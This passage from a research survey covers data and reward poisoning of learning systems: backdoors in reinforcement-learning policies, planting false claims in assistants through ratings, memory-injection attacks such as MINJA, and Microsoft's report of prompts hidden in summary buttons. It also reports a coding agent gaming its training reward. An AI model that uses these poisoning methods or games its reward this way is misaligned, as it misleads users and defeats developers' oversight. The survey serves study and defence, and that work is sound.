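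The experiments divided 50,000 training images into 100 tasks of 500 images, and the attacker poisoned ten of the tasks. On CIFAR-100, the learner trained only the last layer of an image model, and the attacker added 10 to every feature the earlier layers had produced. On CIFAR-10, the learner trained a small network from scratch. The check flagged a pair of tasks when its score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores, and it caught every attack on both data sets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed fairly stable under attack, so monitoring it would have given little warning.

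These attacks were large and sudden, the kind the check should catch. Ten poisoned tasks out of 100 could count as either infrequent or frequent under Hu and Duan's definition, because it depends on what happens as the number of tasks grows.

Their results don't settle what happens with other methods of continual learning. Replay, a common one, stores some old examples and mixes them with new data. In the experiments, the replay method iCaRL resisted the occasional large attacks better than a standard regularisation method without the check, probably because its clean stored examples kept the model from shifting much. It did significantly worse under frequent noise. Hu and Duan left the theory of replay to future work.

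### Poisoning a single task

The attacker in Hu and Duan's theory knows the current model, but an attacker who knows much less can still do damage. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can alter only the current task and has no access to the model or to past and future tasks. The learner stores no old examples, so it cannot use them to correct itself later.

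Standard image corruptions were enough to disrupt training. The poisoned task reduced the model's accuracy on tasks it had already learned and made it worse at learning new ones. This is consistent with Hu and Duan's guarantee for infrequent attacks, which applies to a learner that uses their check and concerns its error after many tasks. A system in the field may have to use the damaged model long before then.

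Pawlak and colleagues also proposed a way to detect poisoned tasks using task vectors, which record how training on a task changes the model's parameters. Like the check between tasks, this method looks for damage in the updates. It is suited to catching an attacker who can poison only one task and must do all the damage at once. An attacker who can poison every task could make each change small enough to resemble ordinary learning.

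## False rewards and staged experience in reinforcement learning

Like AGENTX, the honeypot manager described earlier, a reinforcement learner adjusts its policy to earn more reward. Unlike the learners in the last two sections, which receive the same stream of data whatever they do, it helps to produce its own data, because each action affects the next state, or situation, it meets.

An opponent can manipulate four parts of this experience. If the agent defends a network, the opponent can falsify its observations by making a hijacked machine look clean, or its rewards by changing the scores in its records. The opponent can also change the results of the agent's actions, for example by reinfecting each machine that the agent repairs. Finally, the opponent can choose the situations the agent meets, perhaps by using only one kind of attack while the agent is learning. The last two methods don't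 require access to the agent's computer.

A poisoned classifier gives some wrong answers, but accurate examples keep arriving and may correct it. A reinforcement learner that receives falsely low rewards for a good action takes that action less often, so it collects less of the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### A choice between two actions

Suppose the agent can respond to a suspicious machine by isolating it, which earns an average reward of 1.0, or by restarting it, which earns 0.6. The agent averages the rewards reported for each action. To keep the arithmetic simple, every honest report equals the true average.

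If the agent tries each action once and then always takes the one with the higher average reward, a single false report is enough to stop it from ever isolating a machine again. The opponent lowers the first reported reward for isolating from 1.0 to 0.5, which is below the 0.6 for the other action.

Most agents keep exploring. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the agent picks an action at random in a fixed share of steps, here 10%. With two actions, this means that in 5% of steps it tests the one that looks worse. The opponent therefore has to keep lowering the reported reward for isolating by an average of more than 0.4, for example by taking 0.5 off every report or 1.0 off half of them. If it can't take more than 1.0 off any report, it has to alter more than 40% of them.

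Once the agent prefers restarting, it isolates a machine only about 50 times in 1,000 steps. An attacker who subtracts 0.5 from the reported reward each time changes the rewards by a total of 25. The agent earns 0.62 per step instead of 0.98, a loss of 360 over the 1,000 steps.

The damage also outlasts the attack. If the opponent altered all 50 reports the agent had received so far on isolating machines and then stopped, 13 unaltered reports would bring the average back above 0.6. The agent would need about 260 steps to collect them, because it isolates a machine in only one step in 20.

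Many algorithms explore less over time. This is common for bandits, whose actions don't affect the situations they meet later. The number of times they test an inferior action may grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, T. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) shows that the total amount an attacker must alter the rewards can grow just as slowly. Extending the run from 1,000 steps to a million would then only about double that amount. For UCB, a bandit algorithm that gives rarely tested actions a bonus, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduces the growth to the square root of log T.

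An opponent may be able to change which action takes effect but not the reward. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), the attacker substitutes the worst available action whenever the learner picks one the attacker doesn't want. The number of substitutions again grows only logarithmically. The attack wouldn't work in the two-action example, because replacing "isolate" with "restart" would only make the two look equally good. The attacker would need a third action that earned less than 0.6.

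### Poisoning the rewards

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied agents that learn once from stored records. The attacker knows the records and the learning method, and changes only the rewards. They proved that if the agent has a finite number of states and actions, the attacker can teach it any policy by choosing the right false rewards. Their upper and lower bounds on how much the rewards must change both rise in proportion to how much worse the attacker's policy is than the best one.

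In one test, a simulated vehicle learned from 400 recorded steps to drive to a point. The attack changed the rewards so that the vehicle headed for a different point, one unit away. The total change was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, with both measured as the square root of the sum of squares. Such a small change was probably enough because the new policy differed from the old one mainly in its destination.

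An attacker has a harder task when the agent learns as it goes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learning, in which the agent stores an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The update resembles the running average described earlier, but the effect of a false reward can also spread to the estimates for earlier states.

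The attacker can change each reward by at most Δ. The agent eventually learns the right policy despite the attack if Δ is below

(1 − γ) × (smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state) ÷ 2

In the two-action example, γ is 0 and the gap is 0.4, so this limit is 0.2. An attacker who subtracted 0.2 from every reported reward for isolating and added 0.2 to every one for restarting would only make them equal, at 0.8. If γ is 0.9 and the gap is the same, the limit falls to 0.02, because false rewards can add up over many later steps. Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. This helps only if the attacker can't make correspondingly larger changes.

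A fixed attack always changes the reward for a given step in the same way, while an adaptive attack takes the agent's current estimates into account. In one comparison of the two, the agent moves along a row of five positions with a goal at one end. The attacker wants it to walk into the wall whenever it is at the other end. The agent took an average of 9,430 steps to settle on this policy under a fixed attack and about 30 under an adaptive one.

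The comparison isn't quite fair, because the adaptive attack could change each reward by up to 1 and the fixed attack by only 0.2. But raising the limit helped the best fixed attacks only a little. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones.

Adaptive attacks have the advantage because the attacker can first reward the agent for moving to the position where the attacker wants to teach it something. With a fixed attack, the attacker has to wait for the agent to reach that position by chance. In rows of 3 to 12 positions, the time needed grew roughly exponentially with the length of the row under fixed attacks and linearly under adaptive ones.

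This adaptive attacker knows the environment and sees all the agent's estimates. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm and does nearly as well as a fully informed attack, though it attacks a sequence of agents rather than just one. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked agents based on deep networks without knowing the algorithm or how the environment worked. Altering rewards in a small fraction of training steps made the agents learn poor policies, which is an easier goal than making them learn a particular policy.

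### Changing what actions lead to

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compared false rewards with changes to the results of actions. The attacker knows the environment but not the agent's algorithm. False rewards could always make the attacker's policy look best. Changing results can work by making unwanted actions lead more often to a bad state, but this fails if all states give about the same reward. In a simulation with four states, the attacker could not make its policy look better than every alternative by more than 0.85 in average reward per step.

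The attack that needs the least tampering depends on whether the agent is still learning. If the agent plans once from a fixed description of the environment, the attacker may do best to make the actions the attacker wants look better and the others look worse. If the agent keeps learning, the attacker would have to tamper at every step to keep the wanted actions looking better. Changing only the unwanted actions works better, because the agent takes them less and less often and the average amount of tampering per step falls towards zero.

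Regret, the reward such an agent loses compared with always acting optimally, measures how well it learns. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the agent's regret in the falsified environment limits how often it departs from the attacker's policy. An efficient learner therefore settles on the attacker's policy sooner.

An opponent can also shape an agent's experience through its own behaviour. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker that poisons training by acting as a second agent in the same environment. In the Go experiments, by contrast, the adversary played against a frozen program that did not learn from the games.

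### Backdoors in policies

Attackers can also plant backdoors in policies, so that a trigger makes the agent take an action the attacker has chosen. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumes an attacker who has broken into the computer that trains the agent. After the agent finishes a run of its task, the attacker picks a small random share of the recorded steps, adds the trigger to the observations in those steps and changes the rewards.

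Earlier attacks used fixed rewards, such as +1 for the action the attacker wants and −1 for any other, which can fail when actions affect later rewards. Suppose the attacker wants a car to brake when the trigger appears, but braking earns nothing afterwards and driving on leads to further rewards worth 5. With fixed rewards, braking is worth 1 and driving on is worth −1 + 5 = 4, so the agent drives on. SleeperNets also subtracts the estimated value of whatever follows, so the total is 1 for braking and −1 for driving on. It then adjusts the reward for the preceding step so that the poisoned step doesn't distort what the agent learns about ordinary situations.

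In tests on six tasks, including simulated driving, Atari games and stock trading, the agents always took the action the attacker had chosen when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they earned at least 96.5% as much reward as unpoisoned agents. On a motorway-merging task, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with 0.25% of observations poisoned. The attacker could stop poisoning whenever the backdoor was working perfectly, which reduced the share of poisoned observations to 0.0006% on the trading task.

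Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with versions of two earlier attacks that could not control the agent's actions during training or optimise the trigger. The results average three training runs and use the better of two reward settings. SleeperNets can require very large changes in reward, so a defender who looks for extreme rewards might notice them. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating the training computer, which is difficult for an agent that trains itself in the field.

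Later attacks need different kinds of access:

- *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes an attacker who plants a backdoor through the simulator used for training, without altering any rewards.
- *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) concerns agents that imitate recorded demonstrations. Adding a red patch to 2.31% of the data was enough to make a driving agent accelerate almost every time it saw the patch. The recorded actions were correct, and the agent's ordinary performance stayed about the same.
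- *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports an attack on a real TurtleBot3 robot using a printable trigger. The attacker could alter only some of what the robot sensed.

A backdoor's trigger can be an agent's behaviour rather than a mark on an image. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, describes backdoors that respond to an action by another agent, and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) gives an example triggered by a sequence of actions over four steps. An enemy could activate such a backdoor by moving in a certain way, without tampering with the victim's sensors.

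### Guarantees that depend on total corruption

Other researchers have designed learners that limit the damage from false rewards. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) defines the total corruption, C, as the sum of the largest alteration at each step. It describes an algorithm that works without being given C in advance and whose regret grows in proportion to C. It also proves that any algorithm that performs optimally without corruption can't avoid this growth.

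A simpler method is available if the designer can put an upper limit on C. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a learner that adds a bonus to actions it has tried only a few times, to allow for possible corruption. In the two-action example, this bonus would be the assumed limit divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action.

Suppose the assumed limit is 25, the same amount that made the ε-greedy agent lose 360 in 1,000 steps. If the opponent uses all 25 to lower the reports for isolating, the average after N tries is 1 − 25/N. The bonus of 25/N brings the score back to 1.0, so the score for isolating never falls below its true average. If the opponent instead raises the reports for restarting, that action's score is at most 0.6 + 50/N, which falls to 1.0 after 125 tries. The agent loses 0.4 on each of those tries, or at most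 50 in total, however long it runs.

Even when nobody attacks, an agent with this protection still tries restarting about 62 times before the bonus is small enough to ignore, and loses about 25 by doing so.

The protection fails if the true corruption is too far above the assumed limit. An opponent who subtracts 1.0 from each of the first 42 reports for isolating brings that action's average to zero and its score to 25/42, just under 0.6. The agent then never isolates a machine again, so the opponent can stop altering reports after a total corruption of only 42. For a broader class of learners, *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) likewise offers only the trivial bound once corruption exceeds the assumed level, so the learner may lose as much as possible on every step.

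Even a correct limit on C may be too large to be useful. For bandits whose rewards depend on d features, a standard guarantee, which *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives in its survey of earlier work, is that regret grows roughly as

d√T + dC

If d is 10 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second term reaches T when alterations average 0.1 per step, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee is then useless, because regret can never exceed T. If the alterations are smaller but continue at a constant rate, the guarantee still limits regret, but the average loss per step may not shrink as the agent learns.

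The corruption term is larger when actions affect later steps. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a bound in which this term is also multiplied by H, the number of steps in each run of the task. It proves that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case.

The bounds also depend on when the opponent acts. An opponent who sees each action before altering its reward can mislead the ε-greedy agent by altering 50 reports, which gives a C of 25. An opponent who must commit beforehand doesn't know when the agent will isolate a machine, so they have to plan an alteration of 0.5 for all 1,000 steps, which gives a C of 500. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives nearly optimal bounds against an opponent who sees the action first, but its learner must be given the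 limit on C.

A learner can lose much more if it doesn't know C, the total amount of corruption. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) shows this for a related problem, such as a seller learning what price to charge. If the learner doesn't know C, an opponent can force a loss proportional to T, the number of rounds, with corruption equal to only twice the learner's regret without corruption.

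### Agents that defend networks

Researchers have tested some of these attacks on cyber-defence agents. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) examines whether an agent can keep critical servers running while an attacker poisons its training. It also explores adversarial training as a countermeasure.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) considers four attacks on a reinforcement learning agent that defends a computer network. One attack alters a small share of the agent's rewards, such as 5%, choosing the changes that do the most damage. The other three falsify the states of machines in the network. The first of these does so at random, the second tries to lower the agent's rewards, and the third tries to make the agent less likely to take the best action. The third worked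 best in preliminary experiments.

A defence agent also learns only from what it can detect. Nadeem, Verwer and Yang point out in *Learning About the Adversary* (2023) that an agent reconstructing attackers' behaviour from intrusion alerts can't learn about actions that raised no alert. A skilled intruder can therefore keep their best methods out of the agent's experience without falsifying anything.

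The theory of corruption is difficult to apply here because it compares the agent's rewards with what it would have received without interference. Suppose an intruder attacks an important server whenever the agent isolates a machine and stays quiet when the agent restarts one. The agent's records are accurate, and isolating machines does lead to worse results as long as the intruder keeps this up. But the agent would be learning a response the intruder chose, and the intruder could change tactics once the agent stopped isolating machines.

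## Assistants that learn from users, feedback and stored memories

A learner's rewards can also come from its users. Some developers retrain language-model assistants on users' ratings, or on whether users accept the assistant's suggestions, so anyone with an account can supply part of the reward. An assistant's behavior can also change with use without any change to the underlying model. It may store notes from past conversations and use them later, or look up answers in a collection of documents that other people can edit.

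One way to write an assistant's answer to a question q is

answer = f(θ, q, R(M, q))

As before, θ stands for the model's parameters, or weights. M stands for everything the system has stored, and R(M, q) for the few stored items it retrieves because they resemble the question q. Retraining changes θ, while a new memory or document changes only M. The system as a whole still learns from the new item, because the same question can then get a different answer, even in a new conversation weeks later.

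For an attacker, the three routes differ in how long a false item lasts, whom it reaches and how the operator can undo it:

| What changes | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Until later training weakens it or the developer restores an earlier version | Everyone who uses the retrained model | There is no single entry to delete |
| Stored memories | Until someone deletes the entry or better matches crowd it out | One user if the memory is private, everyone if it is shared | Delete the entry and any later entries that copied it |
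| A collection of documents | As long as the document stays in the collection | Anyone whose question retrieves it | Remove the document, if the operator controls the collection |

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the NIST report lists as a case of poisoning, may not belong in this table. CNN (2016) reported that Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to repeat. Repeating text on command requires no learning. Smerity argued in *TayAndYou* that many of Tay's worst tweets came from its original training data and that it may never have learned from its conversations.

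### Retraining on what users do

The code editor Cursor retrains its Tab model on its users' behaviour. The model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

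Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. Cursor reports that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

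Jain doesn't discuss dishonest users, but the simplified reward shows roughly what they could do. Suppose honest users see a certain bad suggestion 50 times and accept it five times, or 10% of the time. The model should learn not to show it. Eleven false acceptances would raise the total to 16 out of 61, or 26%, and the model would learn to show it. If honest users saw it 50,000 times and accepted it at the same rate, the attacker would need more than 10,000 false acceptances. An attacker would therefore do better to target a rare situation, such as code that uses an obscure library. The real system is harder to predict, because its reward is more complicated and what it learns from one suggestion affects others.

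*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. It trains on large batches because the feedback is noisy, and this should also reduce the advantage an attacker gets from small batches. Before each release, Cursor runs a set of tests on the new version to check for significant regressions.

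Composer's training went wrong in two ways without any attacker. Cursor at first discarded attempts where the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Training then favoured invalid requests on tasks the agent would probably fail, because those attempts earned no penalty. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it scored the agent.

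Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating of this kind is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and notice when the agent doesn't help. This argument is reasonable for honest users, but a hostile user may want the agent to do the wrong thing and would give it good feedback for doing so.

### Planting a claim through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could plant false claims in a model through ratings alone. The attacker can write the prompt and rate the response but can't write the response, so the model has to produce the false claim. The attacker therefore asks it to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the false one whenever it appears.

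Random choice also makes the ratings more effective. For a learner like Tab that chooses between two answers, the average effect of the ratings is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is its current chance of giving the false answer. This is 0.25 when p is one half but about 0.01 when p is 1%. Hillel and colleagues used different training methods but similar reasoning. GPT-5 gave the false statement in response to their prompts 43% of the time, and two smaller models gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

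The researchers simulated the attack rather than carrying it out on a live service. They retrained a model with 7 billion parameters on a log of 2,000 ratings, 10% from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public data set of ordinary preferences. To see what other users would get, they then asked the retrained model questions without the attacker's instructions.

One false claim concerned an invented animal. Before the attack, the model chose the false claim over the true one in 5% of multiple-choice tests. After the attack, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also included the target question in the poisoned prompts. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the kind of general ability check many developers run before release could easily miss the attack.

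The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it reverted to its original answers about the invented animal and about false financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, 16% of its open answers contained the planted claim. Insecure code was easier to plant. With the standard 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote code with the chosen security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to reinforce a behaviour the model already shows sometimes than to make it contradict what it has already learned.

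The training method also mattered. The main results come from KTO, which trains on separate approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect was 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open answers. These effects are far smaller than the KTO results, although the paper calls them comparable.

One user of a popular assistant is unlikely to supply a tenth of all its ratings, so a more realistic test used 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before poisoning. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments on training corpora, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

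This seems to conflict with the Tab example, where honest users could outvote the attacker. The difference is probably that honest users of Tab rejected the same bad suggestion that the attacker accepted. In Hillel and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary ratings came from a general data set and were mostly unrelated to the planted claims, so they did little to correct them. The attack might fail if thousands of honest users asked about the same piece of financial news and approved the true answer. Nobody has tested this in that set-up, and an attacker could choose a subject that few people ask about.

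### Memories that mislead later answers

An assistant with a memory can be misled much faster because the attack requires no retraining. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack on agents that store each question with the reasoning they used to answer it. For each new question, the agent retrieves the three to five most similar records and uses them as examples. All users share one memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user who can't edit it directly.

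Suppose the attacker wants questions about one hospital patient to return a different patient's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds a false reason for looking up the second. If the agent accepts the reason, it stores the question with its own mistaken reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions, including less of the false reason each time, and the agent retrieves the earlier records and repeats their reasoning. Eventually the memory contains ordinary-looking questions with wrong reasoning attached, and the agent will retrieve them when a real doctor asks about the first patient.

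As in test-time adaptation, the system learns from its own wrong outputs, and this can continue without the attacker. The agent in the hospital tests stored every question and answer, so if it misled a doctor, it would store that exchange too. Deleting everything the attacker had sent would not remove that exchange.

Dong and colleagues tested nine victim-target pairs in each set-up. They usually mixed 15 attack questions with 50 harmless ones in random order, then asked 30 new questions about the victim. Injection success is the share of attack questions that produced the intended false reasoning, and attack success is the share of later questions that produced it.

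| Agent's task | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medication records (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% and 76.8%. On questions that didn't mention the victim, the hospital and shopping agents did about as well as before. Performance on the multiple-choice questions fell by 10 points.

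The attack was hard to detect because its questions look like normal requests. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o which kind of substitution to look for, it flagged 131 of 135 attack questions about patient records but none of the 135 in the shopping test. When given a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the shopping attacks. With the same instruction, it flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patient records.

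### How much do genuine records protect?

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) objected in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA's reported rates came from idealised conditions, particularly memories with few genuine records. They quote those rates as over 95% for injection and over 70% for attack success. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent with 50 different wordings of the false reason.

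The attack misled GPT-4o-mini 62% of the time when the model's memory was empty, and 6.67% of the time when the memory already held six genuine records. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, the rate fell from 52.94% to zero. Using four attack questions instead of two made little difference, but retrieving more records helped the attacker. With five records retrieved instead of three, the attack misled GPT-4o-mini 20% of the time, and with ten, 38%.

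Just six records may have had such a large effect in Sunil and colleagues' study because two of them mentioned the victim, whereas none of the 50 harmless questions that Dong and colleagues mixed in did. If an agent retrieves three records, and two genuine records about the same patient match the question best, only one place is left for a false record. Thousands of records about other patients may not fill any of the three places.

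Dong and colleagues' own tests partly support this. When they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80% on the medication records and above 95% in the shopping test. They suggest that questions about MIMIC-III patients are short and alike, so records about other patients do compete for places there.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack. They didn't test this, and it may not hold for a new patient with no earlier records in the agent's memory. Their experiments used only one pair of patients. Their agent compared questions by counting the character changes needed to turn one into another, while Dong and colleagues' agents mostly compared meaning. Some of the difference between the studies may therefore come from the retrieval method.

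The result for ten retrieved records may not apply to a large memory either. Six genuine records and four attack questions make ten, so the agent was probably retrieving everything it had. Still, the result broadly agrees with *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which reports that writing and retrieving memories more freely improves an agent's performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

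Sunil and colleagues also tried giving each new record a trust score, based partly on the language model's own judgement, and storing only those that scored well. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 records it considered, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records and gave all 82 the maximum score, but 54 were malicious. This happened even though the score included a comparison with known correct answers, which an operator usually won't have.

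Their system lowers a record's score as it ages, which is meant to reduce the influence of old poisoned records. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around this by injecting false records just before the victim asks a question, which was also a weakness of the running average.

### Documents that other people can write

Many assistants retrieve documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents might come from a company's shared files, a wiki or the web. A false document can change an answer only if the system retrieves it for the question and the model then relies on it over the other documents.

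A large collection may give little protection against false documents. Suppose a system retrieves five documents and only two genuine ones deal with the question. A false document that closely matches the question can take one of the other three places whether the collection holds a thousand documents or a million. The false document also takes effect as soon as the system can search it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until the next training run.

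Sunil and colleagues cite two studies of such attacks: PoisonedRAG, which adds malicious documents to a collection, and BadRAG. A third, AgentPoison, can plant a backdoor in a collection or memory. Dong and colleagues write that the attacker must write to the store directly and get the trigger into a user's question, so AgentPoison requires more access than MINJA.

Poisoned content can also move from a collection into memory. An agent may read a web page, store what it found and rely on it long after the page has gone. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that false memories caused more corruption when they arrived through tools or other agents than when a user typed them. Agents that stored text unchanged were the most vulnerable. Summarising the text weakened the attack somewhat, and splitting it into separate facts weakened it more. Some of the tested attacks spread the false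 content over several records, each plausible alone. These attacks usually worked only when the agent retrieved several of the records together.

Some published attacks depend on unrealistic conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack that used malicious web pages because it worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. Removing duplicates from the agent's memory would have stopped it.

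### What Microsoft found in email links

Businesses are already trying to alter assistants' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft described companies that hid instructions behind buttons offering to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

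Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All of the prompts came from real businesses rather than criminal groups. Website owners could add such buttons with ready-made tools, whose makers advertised them as a way to increase a site's visibility in AI answers.

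These figures count attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It demonstrated the technique with a fictional website, which an assistant stored in its memory as a trusted source. Microsoft said that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in Copilot, its own assistant.

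Microsoft's account describes plausible harms but gives no real case of anyone losing money or coming to harm. In one hypothetical example, a finance director forgets having clicked a button weeks earlier and commits millions to a cloud provider that a poisoned assistant recommended. Others involve a cryptocurrency investment and a game unsuitable for a child. Microsoft also sells security software, and the account explains how customers can use it to search for the links.

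MINJA needs a memory that many users share, so giving each user a separate memory would block its simplest form. Separate memories wouldn't stop these buttons, because the request comes from the user's own account and changes that user's memory. The buttons affect only people who click them, but the attacker doesn't have to ask repeated questions or know what the assistant has already stored.

Copilot users can see their saved memories and delete them one by one, which is much easier than removing a false claim from a model's weights. But they first have to suspect that something is wrong, and an entry naming a company as a reliable source looks much like a preference they might have asked the assistant to save.

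## Inferring an enemy's plan when the evidence may be staged

Military analysts studying an enemy's movements can see what the enemy does, but they have to infer why. A user checking an assistant's saved memories has much the same difficulty.

Plan recognition means inferring an opponent's goal from the opponent's actions. The observer lists the plans the opponent might be following and estimates how likely each one is to produce the observed action. Bayes' rule combines these estimates with how likely each plan seemed beforehand:

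probability of a plan after seeing the action = (prior probability of the plan × probability of the action under it) ÷ (sum of the same product for every plan)

Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack from the north or the south. An enemy planning a northern attack moves troops northward with probability 0.8. An enemy planning a southern attack, and making no attempt to deceive, does so with probability 0.1. If the observer sees northward movement, the probability of a northern attack is

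(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

But a southern attacker might feint, which means acting in a way that leads the observer to infer a false plan. Suppose southern attackers feint 60% of the time, and a feint produces northward movement with probability 0.9. The probability of seeing that movement before a southern attack is now

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The two plans are equally likely beforehand, so the probability of a northern attack is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.58), which also happens to be 0.58. The observer has seen exactly the same movement, but confidence has fallen from 89% to 58%. Other feint rates give these results:

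| How often a southern attacker feints | Confidence in a northern attack |
|---|---|
| Never | 89% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 87.5% | 50% |
| Always | 47% |

More evidence of the same kind may not help. Suppose the observer sees a second northward movement, with the same probabilities as the first and independent of it given the enemy's plan. An observer who ignored feints would now be more than 98% sure of a northern attack, while one who allowed for them would be 57% sure, slightly less than before. After ten such movements, the second observer's confidence would fall to 34%, because in this example a feint produces the movement more reliably than a real attack does.

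An observer who may be deceived must also consider what the enemy expects them to conclude. *Deceptive robots* (Klock, 1990) describes a simulation in which agents reason about each other's beliefs, both to deceive each other and to predict when another agent is deceiving them.

### Where the 60% could come from

The observer could estimate how often the enemy feints from its past attacks. Suppose the enemy has attacked from the south five times and feinted before three of the attacks. The estimated rate is 60%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Across that range, confidence in a northern attack falls from 79% to 48%. The enemy also chose when to feint, and may have held back at times to make a later feint more convincing.

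Another approach is to consider the enemy's incentives. A feint ties up some of the enemy's own troops, and it achieves little if the defender has no reserves to send the wrong way. This can show whether a feint would be worthwhile, but estimating how likely one is still takes judgement.

The observer doesn't always need an exact feint rate. Suppose a commander will send the reserves north only if a northern attack is at least 75% likely. With the probabilities above, that requires a feint rate below about 21%. The commander then only has to judge whether this enemy feints more than about a fifth of the time, which is easier than judging whether the rate is 50% or 60%.

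### Hiding the real and showing the false

Barton Whaley, who studied military deception, divided it into hiding what is real and showing what is false. A summary by EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks disinformation, lists six tricks from his 1982 theory. In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004), researchers at the US non-profit organisation MITRE, suggest signs of each that an analyst might notice:

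| Trick | What the deceiver does | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Conceals something or blends it into the background | Important things are missing where the analyst expects them |
| Repackaging | Makes one thing look like another | There are too many of the wrong things |
| Dazzling | Overwhelms the observer with other signals | Activity is unusually intense or frequent |
| Mimicking | Copies a familiar pattern | Numbers or arrangements don't quite fit |
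| Inventing | Creates something new and false | It has little history or detail |
| Decoying | Offers a false alternative to the real thing | Different kinds of sensor disagree about it |

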